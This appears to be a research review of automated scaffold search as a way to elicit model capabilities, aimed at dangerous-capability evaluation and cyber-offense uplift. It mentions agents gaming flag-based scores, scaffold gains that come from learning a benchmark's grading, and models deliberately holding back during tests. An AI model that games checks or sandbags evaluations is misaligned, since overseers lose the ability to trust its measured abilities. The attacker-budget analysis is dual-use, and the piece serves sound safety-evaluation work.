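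One search produced a single scaffold for three text classification datasets. The solver had to diagnose diseases from symptoms (Symptom2Disease), predict criminal charges (LawBench) or work out which chemicals react to make a product (USPTO). The original scaffold shows the solver some labelled examples, while the optimised one builds a memory from them and looks up relevant entries. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

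| Dataset and attempts | GPT-OSS-20B, original scaffold | GPT-OSS-20B, optimised | GPT-OSS-120B, original scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease, 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Symptom2Disease, 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench, 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| LawBench, 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| USPTO, 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| USPTO, 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

The small model leads on LawBench at one attempt but not at 64, because most of the search's gain was in reliability. The search added 25.1 points to the small model's pass@1, and 21.0 of those came from tasks the model had already solved at least once in the original scaffold.

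The optimised scaffold also solved seven new LawBench tasks but no longer solved four old ones. The new tasks added 4.64 points on a test of 100 tasks, so the model solved them 66% of the time on average. In the original scaffold it had failed all 64 attempts at each, and chance can't explain a change of that size. On USPTO the optimised scaffold also solved seven new tasks, but only about 3% of the time. A task with that success rate goes unsolved in 64 attempts about one time in six, so the original scaffold may have been able to solve some of these tasks too.

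The scaffolds complement each other. Across them, GPT-OSS-20B solved 60 LawBench tasks and 35 USPTO tasks, the same numbers as the larger model, although it needed 128 attempts per task instead of 64. An attacker who can retry could also split attempts between several scaffolds, so the coverage of any single scaffold understates what the model can do.

The Symptom2Disease results at 64 attempts are nearly meaningless. The dataset has 22 possible diagnoses, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 64 attempts for 95% of cases. LawBench and USPTO require open-ended answers, which are much harder to guess.

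A separate search for GPT-OSS-120B raised its LawBench pass@1 from 28.0% to 38.7%, while its pass@64 went from 60% to 59%. Its pass@64 was still higher than the smaller model's, but its pass@1 remained below the smaller model's 44.0%, so the search probably missed a better scaffold for it.

Kim and colleagues also tested the small model's scaffold on three new datasets, supplying labelled examples from each. Besides the 11-point drop on Banking77 described earlier, pass@64 fell by 6 points on FiNER (financial terms) and 8 on GoEmotions (emotions in short comments). On FiNER and GoEmotions, the optimised scaffold was slightly better with one attempt, but the original was ahead by the second. The original scaffold picks new examples for every attempt, and this variety may have helped it find answers that the optimised scaffold missed on every attempt.

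### Hard questions and app tasks

The results were closer on tasks where the solver has to gather information or take actions. On HotpotQA, Kim and colleagues ran two searches for Qwen3-8B. Both selected scaffolds beat Qwen3-32B in the original scaffold with one attempt per question, and one still did with 128 attempts. On AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort in the optimised scaffolds scored slightly lower than the same model at high effort, both with one attempt and with 128.

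Both benchmarks label their tasks by difficulty, and the reference kept its advantage on the hard ones. The table shows the percentage of hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Benchmark | Original scaffold | Optimised scaffolds | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.73 | 70.73 to 73.17 | 78.05 |
| AppWorld | 82.54 | 88.89 to 92.06 | 92.06 |

Kim and colleagues tested all 40 scaffolds from one HotpotQA search. On the hard questions, every scaffold scored below the larger model at every number of attempts. When the researchers repeated the search with a greater share of hard questions, pass@1 on hard questions rose from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost level with the larger model's 59.51%. Pass@128 stayed at 73.17%, so the new scaffold solved the same number of hard questions within 128 attempts, but more reliably.

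This evidence is weaker than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, of which the larger model would have solved 32 and the optimised small model 30. A difference of two questions could easily be chance. The 40 scaffolds also aren't 40 independent tests, because they all answered the same questions.

The AppWorld figures are consistent with a set of 63 hard tasks. The original scaffold solved 52 of them and the optimised scaffolds solved 56 and 58, so the search probably did improve coverage here. The reference also solved 58, but it was the same model with higher reasoning effort and three times the time limit. The comparison therefore shows that two configurations of one model can reach about the same coverage, but it provides no evidence about larger models. An optimised scaffold at high reasoning effort might have done better than either configuration.

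Tight limits on each attempt probably didn't hurt the HotpotQA scaffolds' performance. Kim and colleagues ran three searches with the usual limits of four model calls, two retrievals and seven passages per retrieval, and three with looser limits of 12 model calls, 12 retrievals and 20 passages per retrieval. Average pass@128 was 87.8% with the tight limits and 87.2% with the loose ones.

A smaller model can also overtake a larger one in coverage. With its own optimised scaffold, GPT-OSS-20B solved 89.0% of all HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B in the original scaffold. On AppWorld, their coverage differed by one task after 64 attempts. An evaluator therefore can't treat a larger model's score in a basic scaffold as the upper limit for a smaller model in a good one.

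### The question about "Blow Out"

To answer one HotpotQA question, the model needs information about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. Both scaffolds search twice before answering. In the original scaffold, the second search restates the question. It never found the page about Litto in 128 attempts, and the model reported that its sources did not mention the producer. In the optimised scaffold, the second search looks for the entity that the first search identified. It found the page in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

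From the 128 failures, an evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 2.3%. That bound would be right for the original scaffold, but the same model succeeded 95% of the time in the optimised scaffold.

More attempts would probably not have helped. The search tool ranks pages by the words they share with the query, so slightly reworded queries return mostly the same pages. Retries can only sample behaviour that the scaffold allows, so pass@k in one scaffold doesn't bound pass@k in another. For this question, pass@1 in the optimised scaffold was higher than pass@128 in the original.

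Zhai and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent has to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so an agent limited to one search can't look up the answer however often it tries. They propose a measure called pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of interaction each. But the two scaffolds in the *Blow Out* example had the same number of attempts and searches. Fixing k and T doesn't settle what a model can solve, because the scaffold also affects how the model uses each round.

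Kim and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the mechanism, and such reversals seem to have been rare in their experiment. On the 41 hard questions, the selected scaffolds increased coverage by one question at most. One case is enough to show that a model that repeatedly fails a question may still be able to answer it, but it doesn't show how often this is true.

### Gains from repairing execution faults

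In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what the search was fixing. They ran the same search procedure for three models in eight programming languages, using real software issues from Multi-SWE-bench. They had each model revise its own scaffold over three rounds on 20 issues per language, then measured the result on other issues, with three attempts at each. The table shows some of the average success rates in percent, with the human-written mini-SWE-agent included for comparison.

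| Model and language | Starting scaffold | mini-SWE-agent | Optimised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Java | 2.9 | 51.4 | 82.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, C++ | 12.9 | 61.9 | 87.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Python | 75.0 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Java | 24.3 | 35.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, Java | 22.9 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Haiku's large gains came mainly from a rule against editing test files. After an agent submits a fix, the benchmark adds its own tests to the code. If the agent has edited the same test files, the changes conflict, the tests can't run, and even a correct fix scores zero. Haiku often added tests to demonstrate its fixes, and the resulting conflicts caused 16 of its 18 C++ failures in the first round. After the search added the rule, the score on the search tasks rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. A reminder to build the code and run the failing test before submitting raised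 it to 72.5%.

Across all the models and languages, the optimised scaffolds improved the success rate on 256 held-out issues. With the starting scaffold, the model had edited test files on 81% of these issues and had otherwise prevented the tests from building on another 7%. These mistakes may not have caused every failure, but the gains were also largest where they were most common. Python submissions rarely had them, and the search didn't help there. GPT-5-mini also made few of them. It mostly failed to find the faulty code or to write a correct fix, and no general rule in a scaffold solves that.

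Yang, Yang and colleagues call these gains compensation rather than a higher ceiling, because among the detected faults they found no case where the scaffold enabled a repair the model could not otherwise have written. Yet many of these gains would count as new tasks solved. Haiku solved only 2.9% of Java issues in the starting scaffold, and an evaluator who treated that score as a measure of its full ability would have missed most of what it could do. A coverage gain can therefore come from a trivial fix to the scaffold, with no improvement in the model's reasoning.

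The size of the gains also depends on the grading rule. Yang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that adding a test would be harmless or at worst questionable outside this benchmark, so part of the improvement comes from learning how the benchmark works. METR would call failures for adding a test spurious.

They also tested whether the search could learn a fact that isn't part of general good practice. They placed an obstacle in the environment that made the failing test stop with an error message stating the remedy. The search never recorded the remedy and produced only its usual advice about checking work. But this was a short search with one procedure, and in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents did write tools suited to the unfamiliar rules of particular games.

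A different search method also produced a mix of more reliable success and newly solved tasks. In *Learning from Research*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent turn ideas from published papers into separate parts of a scaffold and test combinations of them. They ran the original and final scaffolds three times each on 585 held-out AppWorld tasks. With the final scaffold, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded more often on 221 tasks and less often on 57. It had already solved 73% of the 221 improved tasks at least once with the original scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini improved on 200 tasks, 66% of which it had already solved at least once, and did worse on 106.

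The remaining 27% and 34% look like coverage gains, but three attempts are far too few to establish that, because a task with a one-in-three chance of success fails three times in a row 30% of the time. The reliability gain is clearer, since the number of tasks that Qwen solved in all three runs rose from 205 to 333. Much of the improvement again came from fixing how the agent delivered its answers. Attempts with an invalid response format fell from 492 to 206, while attempts that violated a constraint of the task fell only from 91 to 89.

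Coverage can also grow while reliability barely changes. Seyoum and Mittur gave Kimi K3 five attempts at each of 12 hardware debugging tasks, using the original scaffold and two produced by their search.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved at least once | Correct attempts out of 60 | Finished attempts out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 17 | 34 |
| Search for evidence in small steps | 9 | 20 | 58 |
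| The same, with searches in batches | 10 | 21 | 60 |

The number of solved tasks doubled from five to ten, but the model gave only four more correct answers. It had solved the original five tasks in 68% of attempts, and it solved the final ten in 42%. The two new scaffolds together solved 11 tasks, and one of them failed all five attempts at a task that the original scaffold could solve.

The search had used these same 12 tasks, so the result may not carry over to others. Also, 26 attempts in the original scaffold never produced an answer, some because of faults at the model's provider, so part of the coverage gain may come from letting the model finish.

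### Whether the model sets the limit on hard tasks

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a better scaffold mostly improves reliability and that hard tasks require a stronger model. Lin and colleagues' experiments offer similar evidence. Even with its least helpful proposer, the strongest of their three solvers beat the weakest solver with its most helpful proposer by 18.6 to 35.2 points on all three benchmarks. However, a less restricted search might have narrowed the gap.

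Yang, Lai and colleagues compared their optimised Qwen3.5-27B with GPT-5.4 in the original scaffold. On the normal AppWorld test, the search closed about 74% of the gap between the models. On a harder test with apps not used in the search, it closed only 45%. In Wang and colleagues' games, GPT-5.6 Terra scored below Claude Opus 4.8 in a fixed scaffold, even when Terra could freely revise its own scaffold.

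Most of these comparisons didn't include a scaffold search for the stronger model, so they probably understate its advantage. They are good evidence that scaffold search rarely makes up for using a much weaker model. But an inability argument is about how far one particular model can improve, which its gap to a stronger model doesn't show. Opus 4.8 improved greatly in those games once it could revise its scaffold.

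Kim and colleagues' experiments are also a narrow basis for a claim about the limit. They used a single search method, repeated the main searches only three times, and tested solvers with between 8 and 120 billion parameters, which were far weaker than the models whose dangerous abilities evaluators worry about most. A weak solver may fail to use a scaffold that would help a strong one, as Lin and colleagues saw when Qwen3-32B ignored its skills. Stronger solvers could therefore gain more, or they could gain less because they already avoid the faults that a search would repair. The evidence on repeated attempts covers text classification, question answering and simulated apps, and the study of execution faults adds code repair.

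Kim and colleagues' searches also selected scaffolds by average success, which favours reliability. Some of the 40 HotpotQA scaffolds solved more hard questions in 128 attempts than the selected one did, although none matched the larger model. They suggest rewarding success on hard tasks that earlier scaffolds never solved, and keeping scaffolds that succeed on different tasks. Such a search might find more new solutions than theirs did. Testing this would take several hundred hard questions, because 41 are too few to reliably distinguish 73% from 78%.

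## Automated search as a stand-in for an attacker with a fixed budget

For misuse, the practical question is how much a particular attacker could get out of a model with the money and time they have. An evaluator can estimate this by spending the same money and time on improving an agent and then testing it. The estimate doesn't depend on proving that the search found the best possible scaffold, which no search can do, because an attacker doesn't need the best one.

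An attacker has to divide a budget between preparation and the attacks themselves. Suppose someone has a budget B and plans n attacks. They spend b₀ once on a search, which produces the scaffold H(b₀), and then b₁ on each attack. The model's capability relative to that budget is

$$C_M(B,n)=\max_{b_0+n\,b_1\le B} J\big(M,H(b_0),b_1\big),$$

where J is now the average chance of success per attack with a run-time budget of b₁. An attacker with many targets gets more from a search because its cost is spread over more attacks. The result also depends on the search method, so a test with one method gives only a minimum for attackers who could use that method or a better one.

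### Why cybersecurity suits automated search

Wei and colleagues argue that cyber agents are easier for attackers to improve automatically than most other agents. An agent that gains access to a system or extracts hidden information usually gets clear confirmation, so software can score its attempts without an expert. The proceeds from attacks could also justify a large computing bill, since ransomware alone brings in an estimated billion dollars or more a year.

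It also matters whether the attacker can start again after a failure. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can restart from the same state as often as they like. Wei and colleagues call this a non-stateful, or resettable, environment. In a stateful environment, earlier actions have lasting effects. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or the defender may block the attacker's address. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker in a stateful environment gets a single attempt and can improve only beforehand, on similar tasks.

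Success isn't always easy to verify. Many cyber benchmarks are capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which the agent proves it succeeded by submitting a hidden string called a flag. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) cites an argument that agents can game a score based only on the flag. It also cites a benchmark on which agents did well on the separate stages of a simulated attack but completed at most 31% of the full sequences. A search that scores agents on separate stages could therefore overstate what they can do in a complete attack.

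### Five ways to improve an agent

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, in an existing scaffold for CTF exercises. Their main benchmark, InterCode CTF, consists of puzzles from a competition for high school students. They removed 10 unsolvable tasks and split the rest into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks with a similar mix of difficulties. An attempt normally lasted up to 20 rounds, in which the model responds and receives the results of any tools it calls.

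They tried five ways to improve the agent.

| Method | What changes | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing: the agent starts again after a failure | During the attack |
| More rounds | The maximum length of an attempt | During the attack |
| Prompt refinement | Advice added to the task prompt after each failure | During the attack |
| Self-training | The model's weights | Beforehand |
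| Workflow search | The code that controls each round | Beforehand |

Repeated attempts and prompt refinement work only if the attacker can reset the environment. Self-training changes the model, so it isn't scaffold search in the strict sense.

For prompt refinement, the model read the record of its last failed attempt and wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold added this advice to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. For self-training, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 33 successful attempts at development tasks. The workflow search followed the design of Meta Agent Search but used the same Qwen model as proposer and solver. The proposer could rewrite only the function that runs each round, so it could not add new tools.

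### What eight GPU-hours bought

The budget was eight hours on one H100, a chip for running AI models, at a cost of less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks in one attempt. Wei and colleagues report that an attacker with this budget could raise that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%.

However, this compares a single attempt by the original agent with repeated attempts by the improved one. The study also counted how many of the 36 test tasks remained unsolved, on average, after different numbers of attempts.

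| Attempts per task | Unsolved with plain retries | Unsolved with prompt refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Ten plain attempts solved about 81% of the tasks, a relative gain of 39%. An attacker could therefore get nearly all of the headline gain without changing the agent. The top row also gives an idea of the noise. Both columns describe the unchanged agent on its first attempt, yet they differ by 1.1 tasks, more than prompt refinement's lead in any later row.

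Wei and colleagues report that prompt refinement was the most effective of the five methods within the full budget. It needs only one extra model call per attempt, with no development tasks or separate testing, and its advice concerns the task the agent has just failed. But the eight hours allowed 33 plain retries or at most 15 refinements, so one refinement used about as much of the budget as two retries. At that rate, five refinements used slightly more than ten retries, yet they left 8.0 tasks unsolved, compared with 7.0 for the retries. These counts show no clear advantage for refinement, though it may do better later.

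Wei and colleagues also credit refinement with teaching the agent to format its output correctly. Over ten attempts with refinement, the average number of tasks that failed because of formatting fell from 2.9 to 0.2. It fell from 2.4 to 0.1 with plain retries, so the advice probably contributed little to the drop.

The gains were much smaller when the agent had only one attempt. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 rounds reduced the number of unsolved tasks from 16.2 to 15.1, and there was no further benefit at 40 rounds. Self-training took 7.1 GPU-hours, almost the whole budget. The paper reports that it improved the agent's results on the test tasks, but the number of unsolved tasks rose from 16.2 to 16.8. Workflow search did better, leaving 13.2 tasks unsolved, a success rate of 63%.

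### Why the workflow search was costly and noisy

Each round of the workflow search took about two GPU-hours, nearly all of it to run workflows on the development tasks. Writing a new workflow took only 0.06 GPU-hours. Since the final test took another 1.33 GPU-hours, the budget allowed three rounds. With the compute used for one round, an attacker could have made about eight more attempts at every test task.

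For each earlier workflow, the proposer received only the average success rate over five runs of the 54 development tasks. With 270 attempts and a success rate near 60%, that average has a standard error of up to three percentage points, so a slightly worse workflow could easily score higher than a better one. Wei and colleagues saw large swings between successive workflows and attributed them to this weak signal. On the test tasks, the search had made all its progress by the second round. The workflow from that round left 13.2 tasks unsolved, and the one from the ninth left 13.4, after seven more rounds that used about 14 GPU-hours.

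Simply giving the original agent a second attempt raised the share of solved tasks to 68%, compared with 63% for the new workflow in one attempt, and did so at a small fraction of the cost. An attacker who can reset the environment would therefore have had no reason to run this search, but one who can't has only one attempt, and preparation is among the few ways to improve the odds.

The new workflow eliminated formatting failures and nearly stopped the agent from getting stuck on one response. But the agent ran out of rounds on 9.4 tasks, up from 7.3. It might have solved some of these with a higher limit, but the search kept the limit at 20 rounds. The experiment is also a poor guide to what current methods could do, because the proposer was a fairly weak model that was given only code and scores. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, access to the full records of earlier attempts made the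 search far more effective.

### Raising each setting until the score stops rising

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase at least the number of attempts and the number of rounds until scores stop rising, and publish evidence that they have. They point out that many evaluations had not done this. Cybench, a set of 40 harder CTF tasks, allowed three attempts per task, while OpenAI counted 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic counted 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the earlier evaluations they list tried prompt refinement, self-training or workflow search.

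This advice would prevent the simplest kind of underestimate, but a score can also saturate because of a fault in the scaffold. In one of the study's examples, the agent had 60 rounds, began repeating itself in the fifth and kept doing so until the limit. More rounds would not have helped, but a scaffold that detects repetition might have. On Cybench, the agent failed an average of 38.0 tasks with 10 rounds, 37.4 with 20 and 37.5 with 30. An evaluator could fairly call that score saturated, but could not infer from it how the model would perform with a different scaffold.

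Newer models present the opposite problem, because their scores keep rising as the budget grows. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber abilities. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used a tool that condenses the history to fit long attempts in the context window. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones did. AISI used the same type of scaffold for all the models but could not precisely separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

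Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would give about 35%. But going from 50 to 55 million would add only 0.7 points, which an evaluator could easily mistake for saturation. A convincing test therefore has to multiply the budget at each step, which multiplies its cost too.

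One way to decide when to stop is to use Irregular's cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It tends to fall as the budget per attempt grows, because more attempts succeed, and to rise again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that would fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which cost per success is lowest.

The budget at that point is economical, but an attacker may have reason to spend more. Suppose attempts that cost $10 succeed 25% of the time, and attempts that cost $40 succeed 50% of the time. The $10 attempts cost an average of $40 per success, and the $40 attempts cost $80. An attacker who can retry freely would choose the $10 attempts, but one with a single chance at something worth $10,000 would pay the extra $30 to double the probability of success.

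An evaluator who can't reach saturation can at least state the budget. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 AISI estimate that does this. AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks, measured at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, "given a 2.5M token limit". That limit is a twentieth of the 50 million tokens in the other experiment, so the horizons behind the trend probably understate what an attacker with more money could do.

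### Automated search with newer models

The Qwen model is now far behind the best models. It failed about 37 of Cybench's 40 tasks, whereas Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic tested it on, in each of ten trials, according to *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). A search cannot improve on a perfect score, so evidence about searches with newer models has to come from harder tasks.

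*SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) ran such a search on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a description of a known software flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. The agent ran in Codex, and the search could change only a set of written instructions. The same model proposed changes to the instructions and attempted the tasks.

For each training task, SelfOp has the model first identify which check the attempt failed. The model then works out what the agent did wrong without seeing the instructions, so that they don't bias its judgement. It reads the instructions only afterwards, to find what was missing or unclear. The search makes a change only if several tasks support it, and stops when new suggestions become repetitive.

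| Solver | Original instructions | Instructions it wrote itself | Instructions the other model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 67.5% | 62% |

In relative terms, the models' own instructions raised their scores by 45% and 38%. Wei and colleagues reported a gain of about this size, but here both scores are for a single attempt, so this result is much better evidence that an attacker who can't retry could still benefit from preparation. The scores are consistent with a test set of 80 tasks, on which the gains would be 14 and 15 tasks, and luck alone is unlikely to explain gains of that size.

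GPT-5.4-mini also scored ten points higher with GPT-5.4's instructions than with its own. A test in which a model improves only itself would not have shown this difference.

The search was affordable, but it cost more than $36. Ullah and colleagues put the cost of one pass over the benchmark's 1,507 tasks at about $3,000, or $2 per task. At that rate, attempting the training tasks, of which there were fewer than 200, would cost up to $400, not counting the cost of analysing the attempts. The search also used bug reports and the developers' fixes for the training tasks. Wei and colleagues did not allow such outside information, but real attackers can find it in public records of old flaws.

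Ullah and colleagues did not use validation scores to guide the search because such scores are expensive and unreliable. Three versions of their method each scored 50% on 40 validation tasks, then 48%, 41% and 39% on the test tasks. A score near 50% on 40 tasks has a standard error of about eight points, so the validation scores could not have shown which version was best.

Other researchers search over more of the scaffold. Ullah and colleagues describe AgentFlow, which searches over arrangements of several agents and found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in Chrome, two of them critical. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) adds and removes agents, tools and notes to improve agents that defend software. These researchers want to build better security tools and don't use their results to estimate how dangerous a model is.

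### What evaluators use instead

No 2026 system card, METR report or AISI report is known to describe evaluators using automated scaffold search to assess a dangerous capability. A developer could run such a search without publishing it, and readers could miss a brief mention in a long system card. The study by Wei and colleagues is still the clearest published example, and it came from academic researchers and Microsoft, not from a developer testing its own new model.

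Published assessments describe methods other than automated search. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) combines automated benchmarks with expert red teams. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies on CTF tasks and calls the model's offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded". That bound applies to the agent as tested, not to one that an attacker has improved.

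AISI's elicitation protocol comes closer to the idea of an attacker with a budget. It recommends considering how attackers differ in technical skill, expertise and computing resources. But people still improve the agent themselves, guided by a checklist of best practices, and AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft.

Cost may be one reason. The average attempt in AISI's tests with 50 million tokens cost around $10. At that price, a search that tried 60 scaffolds, as a typical Meta-Harness run does, and tested each one once on 50 tasks would cost about $30,000. It would also have to choose between scaffolds based on noisy scores from single attempts. A developer about to release a leading model can easily afford $30,000, but the search also takes time, and evaluators may have only a few weeks before a release.

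Evaluators also need a search less when a model already succeeds. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier simulation and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. A better scaffold could hardly have raised the success rate, though it might have lowered the cost.

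Evaluators could learn much more from a search with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on the same network. Its failures could reflect a limit of the model or a scaffold that an attacker could improve for a few hundred dollars.

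## The argument from the best configuration found to an upper bound

Suppose an evaluator ran such a search with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model still failed every attempt on AISI's simulated network. The evaluator would need six further premises to conclude that no attacker would succeed with the model.

### The six premises

1. The search space covers everything the relevant actor could build, including new tools, combinations of several models and changed weights.
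2. The search came close to the best configuration in that space.
3. Its scores hold on unseen tasks that resemble the dangerous one.
4. The model tried, both when it solved tasks and when it proposed scaffolds.
5. The evaluator matched the actor in skill, budget and feedback.
6. Methods will not improve before the next test.

Write ŝ for the selected scaffold's score on held-out tasks and θ for the score at which the model would be dangerous. The argument is then a chain of inequalities:

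$$\max_{H\in\mathcal R(a,t)}J(M,H)\;\le\;\max_{H\in\mathcal H}J(M,H)\;\le\;J(M,\hat H)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\hat s+\delta+\varepsilon\;<\;\theta.$$

The leftmost quantity is the best configuration that actor a can build by date t. Under premise 1, it is below the best in the search space 𝓗. Under premise 2, the selected scaffold falls short of that best by at most ε, and under premise 3, the measured score is too low by at most δ. Every J is based on the assumption that the model tried (premise 4), and the date t matters because of premise 6. If the actor can retrain the model, the left side must also include every version of M that the actor could produce.

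Premise 5 doesn't appear in the chain. It would be unnecessary if premises 1 and 2 were true, because nobody can beat the best configuration in a space that contains everything they could build. Evaluators need it because they can't establish premise 2. It supports the weaker claim that this actor would not have done better than the evaluator, whatever the true maximum is.

The argument also depends on whose behaviour the evaluator wants to bound. If the bound is on what a person could do with the model, the evaluator's team stands in for that person and must have at least as much skill, labour and equipment. Scaffold search mainly helps with this kind of bound. If the bound is on what the model might do by itself in deployment, a stronger team is not enough, because the model may have held back during the test, or something in its real work may bring out an ability that no test prompt did.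 The evaluator then needs a stand-in for the model, such as a version fine-tuned to do its best, that performs at least as well in the test as the real model would in deployment.

### Actors who can also change the weights

Nearly all the searches described so far keep the model's weights fixed, but an actor who has the weights can train the model and search for a scaffold at the same time. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026, not the group behind the cyber study) tested this combination. Its method, Self-HPO, alternates between two steps. In the first, the model reads the records of its failures and proposes six revised scaffolds, one after another, and the method keeps the best. In the second, reinforcement learning trains the model inside that scaffold, with a reward for each solved task. Tasks the model never solved during training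 become the search tasks for the next round.

The experiment used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, two rounds and 2,484 training tasks. In one version, Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Qwen as the proposer. The figures are percentages of software issues solved, averaged over three runs.

| What changed | Proposer | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 61.0 | 54.2 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
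| Scaffold | The model itself | 65.2 | 54.3 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Weights | None | 67.5 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Both | The model itself | 69.5 | 59.7 | 65.2 | 64.8 |
| Scaffold | Opus 4.8 | 69.1 | 56.5 | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| Both | Opus 4.8 | 71.6 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 66.3 |

An evaluator who only let the model revise its own scaffold would have reported 60.1%, 6.2 points below the best result. With Opus 4.8 as the proposer, the shortfall would have been 2.8 points. These gaps are small, but training ran for only 50 updates per round, and an actor with more computing power could train for much longer.

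Changes to the scaffold and the weights may also strengthen each other. On SWE-bench Verified, the final scaffold with the original weights gained 3.5 points, and the final weights in the original scaffold gained 3.4. Together they gained 8.5, 1.6 points more than the sum. With three runs per score and standard deviations of around a point, the extra 1.6 could be chance. If it is real, an evaluator can't get the combined gain by measuring the effects of training and scaffolding separately and adding them.

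Coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, also rose, from 80.0% to 84.8%. The new agent succeeded 6.1% of the time on tasks that the original agent had failed in all eight attempts.

The best reply is to limit the claim to actors who can't get the weights. If the developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, the search space only has to cover scaffolds, tools and other models. An evaluator can include much of this by giving the proposer a shell, internet access and permission to call any public model. Private tools would still be missing, so the evaluator has to argue separately that these actors have none that matter.

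### The distance to the best design

The calculations for published searches showed that a finite run of failed proposals can't establish premise 2. Defenders of the premise can still argue that better scaffolds bring diminishing gains, so a search that has already gained a lot is unlikely to have missed much. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises along a roughly concave curve as scaffolds become more complex. One piece of evidence is that the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified with a leading model.

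The study hypothesizes this curve but doesn't measure it. Even if the hypothesis is right, it is about complexity, and scaffolds of similar complexity can differ greatly in quality, as in the *Blow Out* example.

Results from different proposers also show how far an ordinary search can fall short. Across 57 runs by Qian and colleagues with 11 configurations of the proposer, the scaffolds scored 0.763 on average, almost 18 points below the scaffold by human researchers. An evaluator who had run one of these searches could still reasonably have been pleased with the result, because every scaffold beat the plain prompt.

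Premise 2 is most plausible for ordinary coding tasks, where many independent teams have built scaffolds that score about the same. Evaluators most need this kind of evidence for dangerous tasks, but they rarely have it because few people have published scaffolds for those tasks.

### From proxy tasks to the dangerous task

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example of an inability argument about cyberattacks. The risk it considers is that a model could help someone without technical skills find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The threshold is the score of a cybersecurity apprentice.

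Testing a scaffold on held-out exercises from the same sets would show whether it works on other exercises, but not whether it works on a power grid. Exercise scores may overestimate or underestimate what an attacker could do to a real target. A scaffold may score well by exploiting the format of the exercises, which a real target lacks. An attacker can also tune a scaffold on a copy of the real target's software, and that scaffold may work much better on the target than any found by searching on exercises.

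*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a real argument of this kind. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind used proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of these.

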